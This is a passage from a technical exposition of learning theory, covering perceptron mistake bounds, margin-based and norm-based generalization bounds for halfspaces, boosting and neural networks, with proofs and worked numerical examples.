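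This goes too far as a criticism of the weighted union bound. Once the shares are fixed, the bound applies to each classifier and assumes only that the data are drawn independently from one distribution. It is also closer to the classical theory than either side suggests, because fewer than $2^{k+1}$ classifiers have descriptions of at most $k$ bits, and these form a small class in the ordinary sense. The choice of description language affects the value of the bound, but the guarantee is valid if the language is fixed before seeing the data.

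Their objection weakens the explanation more than the guarantee. The bound is small only if some classifier with a large share fits the training labels, and no theorem implies that such a classifier exists for photographs of cats and trucks. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why one might. The world may be simple in the relevant sense, though they find this too sweeping to explain much. People may collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Or the preference may suit only some domains, in which case it needs a separate justification for each.

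## Theorems that replace dimension with the margin

A halfspace that separates the training data by a wide margin has much better guarantees than the VC dimension gives. These guarantees replace $d$ with the ratio $(R/\gamma)^2$, which can be small in any number of dimensions. The oldest theorem of this kind, from 1962, bounds the number of mistakes an algorithm makes while learning.

### Novikoff's bound on the perceptron's mistakes

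The perceptron starts with the weight vector $w = 0$ and processes one example $(x, y)$ at a time. Whenever it makes a mistake, meaning $y(w\cdot x) \le 0$, it replaces $w$ with $w + yx$. Suppose every example lies within distance $R$ of the origin and some unit vector $u$ separates the examples with margin $\gamma$, so that $y(u\cdot x)\ge\gamma$ for all of them. Then the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes, regardless of the order of the examples or how often they repeat.

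To prove this, follow two quantities through the first $M$ mistakes. Each correction adds $y(u\cdot x)\ge\gamma$ to $u\cdot w$, so after $M$ mistakes $u\cdot w \ge M\gamma$. The squared length of $w$ changes by

$$\|w+yx\|^2-\|w\|^2 = 2y(w\cdot x)+\|x\|^2 \le R^2,$$

because the perceptron makes a correction only when $y(w\cdot x)\le 0$. After $M$ mistakes, therefore, $\|w\|\le R\sqrt M$. Since $u$ has length 1, $u\cdot w$ cannot exceed $\|w\|$, and so

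$$M\gamma \le R\sqrt M, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M\le\left(\frac R\gamma\right)^2 .$$

If every input has length at most $R$ and some hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes with margin $\gamma > 0$, the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the bound is 100 mistakes, whether the inputs have ten dimensions or a million. The proof uses only lengths and dot products, so the bound also holds in the feature space of a kernel, even when that space is infinite-dimensional.

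In *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, Novikoff (1963) proves that the perceptron makes only finitely many corrections, and calls this theorem one of the most often re-proved results in the field. The paper does not state a bound on the number of corrections, but its two inequalities imply one, which lecture notes such as *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) now state explicitly.

*Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces* (Ben-David, Eiron and Simon, 2002) gives the bound $4/\gamma^2$ for halfspaces with an offset and data in the unit ball. Appending a constant 1 to each input at most doubles the squared radius. The weight vector $(w,b)$ has squared length up to 2, so rescaling it to length 1 can halve the squared margin.

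### How many points halfspaces can shatter with a margin

A margin requirement also limits shattering. Halfspaces shatter points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ *with margin $\gamma$* if for every labelling $y_1,\dots,y_m$ some unit vector $w$ satisfies $y_i(w\cdot x_i)\ge\gamma$ for all $i$. The *fat-shattering dimension* at scale $\gamma$ is the size of the largest such set. For points within distance $R$ of the origin, it is at most $(R/\gamma)^2$.

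The proof averages over random labels. For any labelling, adding up the $m$ inequalities gives

$$m\gamma \le w\cdot\sum_i y_ix_i \le \Big\|\sum_i y_ix_i\Big\| .$$

Let the labels be fair coin flips $\sigma_i$. The cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j(x_i\cdot x_j)$ in the squared length of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$ average to zero, so the expected squared length is $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\le mR^2$. Some labelling therefore gives a sum of length at most $R\sqrt m$, so $m\gamma\le R\sqrt m$ and hence $m\le(R/\gamma)^2$.

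(The general definition, for arbitrary real-valued functions, allows each point its own threshold instead of zero. Adding the inequalities for a labelling and for its exact opposite cancels the thresholds and gives the same bound.)

Orthogonal vectors reach this limit. For the unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_d$ with any labels $y_1,\dots,y_d$, the vector $w = (y_1,\dots,y_d)/\sqrt d$ has length 1 and gives every point a margin of $1/\sqrt d$. No unit vector gives all the points a larger margin, because $\|\sum_i y_ie_i\|=\sqrt d$ for every labelling. With $R=1$ we get $(R/\gamma)^2=d$, which is the VC dimension of homogeneous halfspaces. The margin and the dimension therefore give the same measure of complexity on the one-word emails that make learning hard for every algorithm.

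Even if the data are guaranteed to have a margin of 0.1, an adversary can build the hard distribution from 100 of the same orthogonal vectors, since these can be separated with margin 0.1 whatever their labels. (The blank email needs its own coordinate, because at the origin its margin would be zero.) The lower bound on the expected error then holds with about 100 in place of $d$. In general, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below the order of $\min\{d,(R/\gamma)^2\}/n$ on separable data (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020, *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*).

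### The margin is known only after seeing the data

The VC theorem does not hold with 100 in place of $v$ for "halfspaces with margin at least 0.1", because these halfspaces are not a fixed class. A halfspace can have margin 0.1 on one sample and 0.001 on the next, so membership depends on the sample, while the union bound requires a class fixed before the sample is drawn. Fixing $\gamma$ in advance does not solve the problem, because the margin condition restricts only the scores of the training points, and new points may fall right next to the boundary.

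Vapnik's *structural risk minimisation* lets the learner pick a class after seeing the data, but the nested sequence of classes must be fixed in advance. Each class has its own bound, proved with its own share of $\delta$. Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, extended the method to sequences that depend on the data, with the margin as the leading example.

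To see how a margin enters the proof, fix $\gamma$ and draw a second sample, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did. Suppose $w$ has margin at least $\gamma$ on the whole training sample but makes many mistakes on the second one. Choose a finite list of functions such that every score function $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ is within less than $\gamma/2$ of one of them on all $2n$ points. Let $g$ be the function on the list that approximates $w$ in this way. Then $y\,g(x)$ is above $\gamma/2$ at every training point and below $\gamma/2$ at every mistake in the second sample. Randomly swapping points between the two samples would rarely produce such a lopsided split, and the union bound runs over the list instead of over all labellings.

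The length of the list therefore replaces $\Pi(2n)$. A version of the Sauer–Shelah lemma that uses the fat-shattering dimension instead of the VC dimension bounds the logarithm of this length by $O((R/\gamma)^2\ln^2n)$, regardless of the number of coordinates.

This covers a single $\gamma$. To allow any margin, repeat the argument for $\gamma = R, R/2, R/4$ and so on, with failure probabilities $\delta/2$, $\delta/4$, $\delta/8$ and so on. Whatever margin turns up, one of these values is within a factor of two below it. The extra cost is a term of order $\ln(R/\gamma)$, negligible beside $(R/\gamma)^2$. In this way Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every halfspace with margin $\gamma$ on all the training examples has error at most

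$$c\,\frac{(R/\gamma)^2\ln^2n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for some constant $c$, provided the whole distribution lies in the ball of radius $R$.

### When a few points spoil the margin

A single mislabelled email can reduce the smallest margin to zero. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1999), in *Margin Distribution and Soft Margin*, mention a debate at the time over whether a more robust function of all the margins could replace the minimum. The usual choice is the *margin loss* $\mu$, the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most $\gamma$, mistakes included. Anyone applying a bound that uses $\mu$ may try every $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ lowers $(R/\gamma)^2$ but raises $\mu$.

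Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor also proved a bound of this soft kind. The table uses $k = (R/\gamma)^2$ and lists what each theorem adds to $\mu$, omitting constants and the terms in $\delta$. The last two columns evaluate the expressions at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $k = 100$.

| Theorem | Added to $\mu$ | $\mu=0$ | $\mu=1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, 1999 | $k\ln^2n/n$ if $\mu=0$, otherwise $\sqrt{k\ln^2n/n}$ | 0.019 | 0.138 |
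| Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002 | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| McAllester, 2003 | $\sqrt{\mu k\ln n/n}+k\ln n/n+\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ | 0.0051 | 0.0088 |
| Grønlund and colleagues, 2020 | $\sqrt{\mu k\ln n/n}+k\ln n/n$ | 0.0014 | 0.0051 |
| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | $\sqrt{\mu k\ln(e/\mu)/n}+k\ln(en/k)/n$ | 0.0010 | 0.0034 |

Bartlett and Mendelson used Rademacher complexity to remove the logarithms from the soft bound, but their result does not improve when $\mu$ is zero. McAllester's bound was the first to pass smoothly between the hard and soft cases. It uses a *PAC-Bayes* argument, a version of the weighted union bound that averages over a distribution of weight vectors around $w$. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002), an earlier paper that also used this kind of argument, had already reduced the constants to 9 or 18; in earlier papers they were 1,000 or unspecified.

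McAllester's last term, $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, remains even if every training point has a wide margin. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, got rid of it, and Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, removed the remaining slack. Their theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every homogeneous halfspace and every $\gamma$ with $1\le k\le n$ satisfy

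$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)\le\mu+c\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mu\big(k\ln\frac e\mu+\ln\frac e\delta\big)}{n}}+\frac{k\ln\frac{en}k+\ln\frac e\delta}{n}\right).$$

In the first term, every training point inside the margin counts as a mistake. The square root accounts for random variation in the number of such points in the sample. If no point lies inside the margin, only the final fraction remains. The terms in $\delta$ come from the confidence level.

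This is almost exactly the first-order VC bound for halfspaces, with $(R/\gamma)^2$ in place of the VC dimension and the margin loss in place of the training error. Like the VC bound, it has a lower bound that matches it up to a constant. Grønlund and colleagues constructed distributions on which, with constant probability, some halfspace with margin loss at most $\mu$ has an error that exceeds its margin loss by an amount of the same order as the upper bound allows. Larsen and Schalburg concede that their improvement may look small, but it means that only the constant can still be improved in a bound that covers every halfspace and uses only $\gamma$, $\mu$, $n$ and $\delta$.

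### Projecting to a few dimensions and counting

The proofs of the last two bounds first reduce the dimension and then count. Let $R=1$ and let $A$ be a matrix with $p$ rows and $d$ columns, with independent Gaussian entries of mean 0 and variance $1/p$, so that multiplying by $A$ turns vectors with $d$ coordinates into vectors with $p$. On average $(Aw)\cdot(Ax)$ equals $w\cdot x$, and for vectors of length 1 the error is typically about $1/\sqrt p$. If $p$ is a large multiple of $1/\gamma^2$, this error is small compared with $\gamma$, so a point with margin $\gamma$ usually stays on the correct side.

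Ben-David and colleagues show that the projection to $p$ dimensions moves the score of a given point by $\gamma$ or more with probability at most $4e^{-\gamma^2p/8}$. Keeping all $n$ training points on the correct side of one halfspace therefore takes at most about $8\ln(4n)/\gamma^2$ dimensions. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $n=10{,}000$, that is 8,478 dimensions, even if the original data had a million.

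The projected weight vector $Aw$ can still vary continuously, so Grønlund and colleagues round each coordinate at random to a neighbouring multiple of $1/\sqrt p$, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. Rounding changes the scores about as little as projecting does. Only $e^{Cp}$ grid points, for some constant $C$, have bounded length, so the ordinary union bound for finite classes applies with $\ln|H|$ of order $p$. With $p$ of order $k\ln n$, large changes in score are rare enough to ignore, and for data with no points inside the margin this gives an error of order $k\ln n/n$. The projection is used only in the proof, so the classifier can be trained on the original data.

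Larsen and Schalburg use fewer dimensions, of order $k\ln(e/\mu)$, so the projection disturbs too many points to ignore. But it disturbs nearly the same fraction of training points as of new points, so most of the effect cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. They prove this using the symmetry of Gaussian matrices. Once all inputs are rescaled to the same length, the probability that a point changes sides depends only on its margin, and a Rademacher argument then bounds how far the two fractions can differ.

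### The max-margin classifier does not need the logarithm

Larsen and Schalburg's bound covers every halfspace with the given margin. A bound without the logarithm holds for the max-margin classifier specifically, as in the theory based on dimension. Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave the version for the expected error in 1974, and it rests on a deterministic fact about the data. If we leave out each training example in turn, train on the rest and test on the one left out, the max-margin classifier makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes.

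Here is a proof for homogeneous halfspaces. Write $z_i=y_ix_i$ and let $u$ be the shortest vector with $u\cdot z_i\ge1$ for every $i$. It points in the max-margin direction and has length $1/\gamma$. The standard optimality conditions give $u=\sum_i\alpha_iz_i$, where the weights $\alpha_i\ge0$ add up to $\|u\|^2=1/\gamma^2$ and are positive only where $u\cdot z_i=1$. Let $v$ be the corresponding vector when example $i$ is left out, and suppose $v$ misclassifies that example, so $v\cdot z_i\le0$.

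Since $v$ is the shortest vector that satisfies the other constraints, and $u$ satisfies them too, $v\cdot(u-v)\ge0$. In the sum $u\cdot(u-v)=\sum_j\alpha_jz_j\cdot(u-v)$, every term with $j\ne i$ is at most 0, because $z_j\cdot u=1$ wherever $\alpha_j>0$ and $z_j\cdot v\ge1$. Therefore

$$\|u-v\|^2\le u\cdot(u-v)\le\alpha_i\,z_i\cdot(u-v)\le\alpha_iR\,\|u-v\| .$$

On the other hand, $z_i\cdot(u-v)\ge1$, so $\|u-v\|\ge1/R$, and the two bounds together give $\alpha_i\ge1/R^2$. The weights add up to $1/\gamma^2$, so there are at most $R^2/\gamma^2$ such examples.

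*Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) uses Lagrange multipliers to derive a similar leave-one-out inequality for the max-margin classifier. Only the last step uses probability. It applies the held-out-example argument given earlier to show that the expected error after training on $n$ examples is at most the expected value of $(R/\gamma)^2$ on $n+1$ examples, divided by $n+1$.

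A version that holds with high probability took much longer. Hanneke and Kontorovich announced one in 2020, relying on the claim that at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ training examples are essential, meaning that removing any one of them changes the classifier. That claim is false as stated. A counterexample has the points $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$ labelled +1 and the point $(-1,0)$ labelled −1. Here $\gamma=1$ and $R^2=1.01$, so the claim allows only one essential example, but removing either of the first two points tilts the boundary. The removed point is still classified correctly, so the leave-one-out bound still holds.

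Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, proved the result by a route that does not use this assertion. With probability at least $1-\delta$, if a homogeneous halfspace separates the sample, the max-margin one has error at most

$$\frac{648}{n}\left(\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}+\ln\frac1\delta\right),$$

where both $R$ and $\gamma$ come from the training data. The proof extends leave-one-out testing to leaving out $\ell$ examples at once. Among $n+\ell$ examples in the unit ball, it counts the sets of $\ell$ examples that the classifier trained on the other $n$ gets *entirely* wrong, with $(R/\gamma)^2$ at most $k$. There are at most $e^{8k+2\ell}$ of them, out of at least $(n/\ell)^\ell$ possible sets. A classifier with error $\eta$ gets $\ell$ fresh examples all wrong with probability $\eta^\ell$, so large errors must be rare. Taking $\ell$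 slightly above $8k+\ln(1/\delta)$ gives the bound, apart from a small correction for new points that lie further out than any training point.

### An example in a million dimensions

Suppose we have 10,000 training emails with 1,000,000 features each, every feature vector is scaled to length 1, and some homogeneous halfspace separates the emails with margin 0.1. The VC bound is vacuous because there are 100 dimensions per example, but the perceptron has a useful guarantee whose constants are all known.

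Run it through the emails again and again until it completes a pass without a mistake. By Novikoff's bound it makes at most 100 corrections in all, so at most 100 emails ever influence $w$. Deleting any of the others would leave the whole run unchanged. The block argument used earlier for the max-margin classifier therefore applies, with the number of mistakes $M$ in place of $d+1$. An extra logarithm appears because nobody knows $M$ beforehand. Hanneke and Kontorovich obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for $M<n/2$,

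$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)\le\frac2{n-2M}\left(M\ln4+\ln\frac{(M+1)(M+2)}\delta\right).$$

For $M=100$ and 99% confidence, this is $\frac{2}{9{,}800}(138.6+13.8)$, or 3.1%. If the perceptron happened to make only 30 mistakes, the bound would be 1.1%.

The other theorems depend more heavily on their constants. At the same confidence, Larsen and Schalburg's bound would be 5.7% if $c$ were 1 and 57% if $c$ were 10, but their theorem does not give the value of $c$. The bound with the constant 648 is 6.8, which is vacuous, and it would fall below 1 only with about 68,000 examples. If the whole distribution has radius 1 and margin 0.1, the leave-one-out argument shows that the max-margin classifier's expected error is at most 1%. The lower bound from 100 orthogonal vectors is about 0.18%, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected error much below that with a margin of 0.1.

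These results depend on the margin of 0.1, which is a strong assumption. In a million dimensions, the distance from a unit vector to a randomly oriented hyperplane through the origin is typically about 0.001. Random labels would rarely allow a margin of 0.1 either. The averaging argument for fat-shattering, together with Markov's inequality, shows that random labels on $n$ points admit margin $\gamma$ with probability at most $(R/\gamma)^2/n$, which is 1% here. A halfspace that fits random labels would typically have a margin of about 0.01 or less, which makes $(R/\gamma)^2$ at least about $n$ and the bounds vacuous. Unlike the VC bound, a margin bound can therefore differ between real and random labels.

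If the margin on the real labels were 0.01, the perceptron bound would give no guarantee at this sample size. Steinwart (2001) pointed out that margin-based guarantees usually need large margins on the training set, and that it was not yet known which distributions and kernels provide them.

### Classes that no choice of features gives a large margin

A kernel lets us choose the feature space, but Ben-David and colleagues showed that for most classes that are easy to learn, no choice of features gives a large margin. They consider $N$ possible inputs and a class of $N$ classifiers on them. An *embedding* sends every input to a vector in the unit ball so that each classifier becomes a halfspace. Giving each input its own axis always works, but the margin is then $1/\sqrt N$ and $(R/\gamma)^2$ equals $N$, so the margin bounds are of no use until the sample is larger than the whole input space.

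Their theorem is that hardly any class of bounded VC dimension allows much better. For any fixed $r\ge2$, as $N$ grows, all but a vanishing fraction of the classes with VC dimension below $2r$ have no embedding with a margin larger than

$$\frac1{\sqrt{N^{\,1-1/r-2^{-r}}}} ,$$

whatever the dimension of the feature space. For VC dimension below 20, the exponent of $N$ under the root is about 0.9. If a million inputs is enough for the asymptotic formula to apply, the best margin is about 0.002 and $(R/\gamma)^2$ is about 250,000. The VC bound for the original class would need only a few thousand examples to guarantee 10% error in the realisable case. The conclusion still holds if each halfspace may mislabel a small fraction of the inputs.

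The proof uses random projection in the opposite direction. Projecting a large-margin embedding of a class would give an embedding in few dimensions. But halfspaces in few dimensions can realise only a limited number of $N$-by-$N$ label tables, and far more tables than that have low VC dimension, so most of the tables with low VC dimension have no large-margin embedding.

This argument shows that such classes are common but does not construct one. A concrete but milder example is the class of rules "+1 up to some cut-off, −1 after it" on the inputs $1,2,\dots,N$, which has VC dimension 1. An adversary can force any algorithm that learns one example at a time to make $\lfloor\log_2N\rfloor$ mistakes by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. By Novikoff's bound, an embedding in homogeneous halfspaces with margin $\gamma$ would allow at most $1/\gamma^2$ mistakes, so $\gamma\le1/\sqrt{\lfloor\log_2N\rfloor}$.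 Forster and colleagues later found the exact maximum margin, which is about 0.10 for a million inputs. $(R/\gamma)^2$ is therefore at least about 95 for that many inputs and grows without limit as $N$ does, while the VC dimension stays at 1.

Ben-David and colleagues do not conclude that SVMs are useless, remarking that the vast majority of classes, which do not embed well, are of little concern if the classes that matter in practice do. Rules that require certain yes-or-no features to be present and others to be absent form one class that embeds well. With 20 features there are about a million possible inputs, but coding yes as +1 and no as −1 and scaling the vectors to length 1 gives every such rule a margin of at least 1/20, so $(R/\gamma)^2$ is at most 400.

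## Theorems that replace dimension with the size of the weights

The margin bounds describe a halfspace by how far the data lie from its boundary, after scaling $w$ to length 1. We can instead leave $w$ unscaled and limit its length. For halfspaces the two descriptions are equivalent, but a limit on the weights can use measures of size other than Euclidean length. It also extends to layered networks, where the distance from a point to the boundary is hard to compute.

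### Linear functions with bounded weights

Let $F$ be the set of score functions $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le B$, for inputs within distance $R$ of the origin. The definition of Rademacher complexity applies to real-valued functions as well as to classifiers. For given coin flips $\sigma_i$, the best $w$ points in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so

$$\mathfrak R_n(F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\sup_{\|w\|\le B} w\cdot\sum_i\sigma_ix_i=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

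The first inequality holds because the average length of a random vector is at most the square root of its average squared length. We calculated that average squared length in the fat-shattering proof. The dimension $d$ does not appear. If the inputs are orthogonal and all have length $R$, both inequalities are equalities, so no better bound holds for every sample.

The step before the last depends on the root-mean-square length of the points rather than on $R$, so a few distant points have little effect on the bound. If 9,999 emails have length 1 and one has length 100, then $R=100$, but the root-mean-square length is only 1.41.

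### From scores to errors

Limiting the length of $w$ excludes no classifier, because shrinking $w$ leaves the sign of every score unchanged. The limit matters only if a small score counts as a partial mistake. For a threshold $\theta>0$ and a score $t=y(w\cdot x)$, the *ramp loss* is 1 if $t\le0$, 0 if $t\ge\theta$, and $1-t/\theta$ in between. It is never smaller than the classification error, and its steepest slope is $1/\theta$.

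The *contraction lemma* states that applying a function $\psi$ of slope at most $G$ to every score multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most $G$. To prove it, hold all the coin flips fixed except $\sigma_1$. The best function may differ between $\sigma_1=+1$ and $\sigma_1=-1$, so averaging over $\sigma_1$ gives half the maximum, over pairs of functions $f$ and $g$, of

$$\psi(f(x_1))-\psi(g(x_1))+(\text{other terms for }f)+(\text{other terms for }g).$$

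The difference between the first two terms is at most $G|f(x_1)-g(x_1)|$. Swapping $f$ and $g$ does not change the sum of the other terms, so we may assume $f(x_1)\ge g(x_1)$ and drop the absolute value. This gives the expression we would have had with $Gt$ in place of $\psi(t)$. Repeating this for each coin flip proves the lemma.

With the ramp loss, $G=1/\theta$. The standard Rademacher theorem then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $w$ of length at most $B$,

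$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)\le\mu+\frac{2BR}{\theta\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mu$ is the fraction of training examples with $y(w\cdot x)<\theta$. The theorem requires us to choose $B$ and $\theta$ before seeing the data. As with the margin, we can get around this by trying a doubling sequence of values, at a small logarithmic cost.

If $w$ has length $B$, a point with score $\theta$ is at distance $\gamma=\theta/B$ from the boundary, so the middle term is $2R/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. Fixing $B=1$ makes the threshold equal to the margin. Fixing $\theta=1$ instead gives the max-margin classifier a weight vector of length $1/\gamma$, as in the leave-one-out proof. Multiplying $w$ by ten multiplies both $B$ and the scores by ten, so the distances and predicted labels stay the same. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the same point about networks, that a norm is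 meaningful only relative to the scale of the outputs, because the number of errors does not depend on that scale.

For 10,000 emails of length 1 and a margin of 0.1, the Rademacher bound is 21.5% with 99% confidence, in any number of dimensions. The perceptron bound for the same case was 3.1%. The Rademacher bound is weaker because it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ even when $\mu=0$, a defect that the tight halfspace margin bound fixes. But the Rademacher bound has a short proof and explicit constants, and it uses almost nothing specific to Euclidean length.

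### Adding up the weights instead of squaring them

Suppose we limit the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1=\sum_j|w_j|\le B_1$, and every input coordinate lies between $-R_\infty$ and $R_\infty$. The best $w$ now puts all its weight on the coordinate where $s_j=\sum_i\sigma_ix_{ij}$ is largest in absolute value. We therefore need the expected maximum of the $2d$ numbers $\pm s_j$. For any $\lambda>0$,

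$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb E\max_j|s_j|}\le\sum_j\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda s_j}+e^{-\lambda s_j}\big]\le2d\,e^{\lambda^2nR_\infty^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathfrak R_n\le B_1R_\infty\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}} .$$

The dimension enters only through $\sqrt{\ln d}$. Going from 1,000 coordinates to a million raises the bound by 38%.

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) gives a version for every $\ell_p$ norm, $\|w\|_p=(\sum_j|w_j|^p)^{1/p}$. For $p$ between 1 and 2, the bound still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, with a constant that grows as $p$ approaches 1, up to a limit set by the logarithm of the dimension. For $p$ above 2, the bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/p}$.

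Whether the $\ell_1$ or the $\ell_2$ bound is smaller depends on the problem. Suppose a million features are all $\pm1$ and the classifier uses ten of them, each with weight 1. Then $\|w\|=\sqrt{10}$ and $R=1{,}000$, so $BR$ is about 3,160, while $B_1R_\infty\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$ is about 54. With $\theta=1$, the $\ell_2$ bound requires four billion examples to bring the middle term of the error bound down to 0.1, and the $\ell_1$ bound requires 1.2 million. Suppose instead that each email contains 100 words from a dictionary of a million, and the classifier gives every word a weight of $\pm0.001$. Then $BR$ is 10 and $B_1R_\infty\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$ is about 5,400. Text may be closer to this second case, since Joachims found useful information even in the lowest-ranked words.

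Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that the difference between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties is not an artefact of the bounds. With an $\ell_1$ penalty, logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. Any *rotationally invariant* algorithm, meaning one whose predictions do not change if we rotate all the inputs together, needs a number proportional to $d$ in the worst case, even when a single feature determines the label. SVMs and logistic regression with an $\ell_2$ penalty are rotationally invariant. To construct such a case, we take a distribution that is hard for the algorithm, labelled by some $w$, and rotate it until $w$ lies along the first axis. The label then depends on one feature alone, but the algorithm does no better than before.

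The difference can be large. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, each with 1,024 coordinates of $\pm1$, and every two inputs are orthogonal, as the rows of a Hadamard matrix are. The label is the 17th coordinate, which is +1 for half of the inputs. The perceptron and the homogeneous SVM return a weighted sum of training examples, so every unseen input gets a score of exactly 0. After 20 examples, both mislabel at least 48% of the inputs.

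We could instead choose the $w$ with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm among those that score at least 1 on all 20 examples. Its norm is 1, so it can give positive weight only to coordinates that match all 20 labels and negative weight only to coordinates that contradict all 20. A wrong coordinate matches all 20 labels with probability $2^{-20}$. The chance that any of the 1,023 wrong coordinates matches or contradicts all 20 is about 0.2%, so the method almost always finds the right classifier. The bounds are more conservative, but they rank the methods correctly. The middle term of the error bound falls to 1/2 at 244 examples for $\ell_1$ and at 16,384 for $\ell_2$. The advantage of $\ell_1$ disappears if we rotate the inputs so that the useful direction no longer lies along an axis.

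### Boosting as a linear classifier

*Boosting* combines many simple rules, such as small decision trees, into a weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known version, adds one rule per round and gives more weight to the training examples that the current vote classifies wrongly or only narrowly correctly. In many experiments, its test error kept falling long after its training error reached zero, even though each round made the vote more complicated.

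Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee explained this in 1998 using $\ell_1$ geometry. Let $h_1,\dots,h_N$ be the available rules, each with output $\pm1$. The vote is the sign of $\sum_jw_jh_j(x)$, with $\sum_j|w_j|=1$. This is a linear classifier whose inputs are the outputs of the $N$ rules, so $B_1=R_\infty=1$ and the complexity is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2N)/n}$, which does not depend on the number of rounds. The margin of an example is the weight of the rules that classify it correctly minus the weight of those that do not.

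Training error can be zero even when the vote on every example favours the correct label by only 51 to 49, a margin of 0.02. Further rounds of boosting can widen these majorities. With a million possible rules and 10,000 examples, the middle term of the error bound falls from 5.4 at a margin of 0.02 to 0.22 at a margin of 0.5. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, count this explanation among the major successes of margin theory.

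Leo Breiman then tested the idea that larger margins had caused AdaBoost's success, using a boosting algorithm called arc-gv, which maximises the smallest margin. In his experiments, arc-gv reached larger margins than AdaBoost when both used trees with the same number of leaves, but its test error was higher. This contradicted the idea but not the theorem, which is only an upper bound.

Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiments in 2006 and confirmed the result. They also found that arc-gv had built deeper trees, so its rules were more complex even though they had the same number of leaves. When they restricted both algorithms to trees with a single split, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins on most examples and a lower test error. These findings defend the margin theory, but using the depth of the trees requires dividing the rules into finer classes,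 because a bound that covers all trees with a given number of leaves has the same complexity term for both algorithms. The smallest margin, which the hard-margin SVM maximises, is also a poor summary of the other margins.

### Networks with one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer also takes a weighted vote, but it learns the voters. Its output is $\sum_jv_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x)$, where each hidden unit applies an *activation function* $\phi$, such as $\max(0,t)$, to its own linear score. Suppose the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most $A$, including those entering the output unit. The best output weights for given coin flips put everything on one hidden unit. A single unit is a linear function followed by a function of slope at most 1, so the contraction lemma applies, and

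$$\mathfrak R_n\le2A^2R_\infty\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}n}.$$

The factor 2 allows the output weight to have either sign. The number of hidden units does not appear at all.

Peter Bartlett proved the first theorem of this type in 1998, with an error term of order $A^3\sqrt{(\ln d)/n}$ up to further logarithms. He summarised it as showing that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network. But the two are related in practice. For example, a network with 10,000 hidden units has $A\ge100$ even if each output weight is only 0.01.

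### Deeper networks

Write a network with $L$ layers as

$$f(x)=W_L\,\phi(W_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x))),$$

where each $W_l$ is a matrix whose rows are the weights entering the units of layer $l$, and $\phi$ acts on every coordinate. The *Frobenius norm* $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that

$$\mathfrak R_n\le\sqrt2\;2^{L-1}\,\frac{R\prod_l\|W_l\|_F}{\sqrt n}$$

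for the class of networks whose layers have at most these norms. The proof removes one layer at a time. Each removal multiplies the bound by the norm of the layer and by a further factor of 2, which comes from applying the contraction lemma to vectors instead of single numbers.

Limiting only the Euclidean length of the weights entering each unit does not make the width irrelevant. Neyshabur and colleagues show this by copying a unit $m$ times and adding a unit that averages the copies. The output does not change, but the averaging unit has $m$ weights of $1/m$, with a total length of only $1/\sqrt m$. With enough copies, networks of three or more layers can shatter any number of points while keeping these norms arbitrarily small, so no bound based on these norms alone can hold for every width.

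The factor $2^{L-1}$ turned out to be avoidable. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, work with the average of $e^{\lambda Z}$, where $Z$ is the best agreement with the coin flips, and take the logarithm at the end. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but inside the logarithm, where $2^L$ becomes $L\ln2$. With the best $\lambda$ the result is

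$$\mathfrak R_n\le\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\frac{R\prod_l\|W_l\|_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

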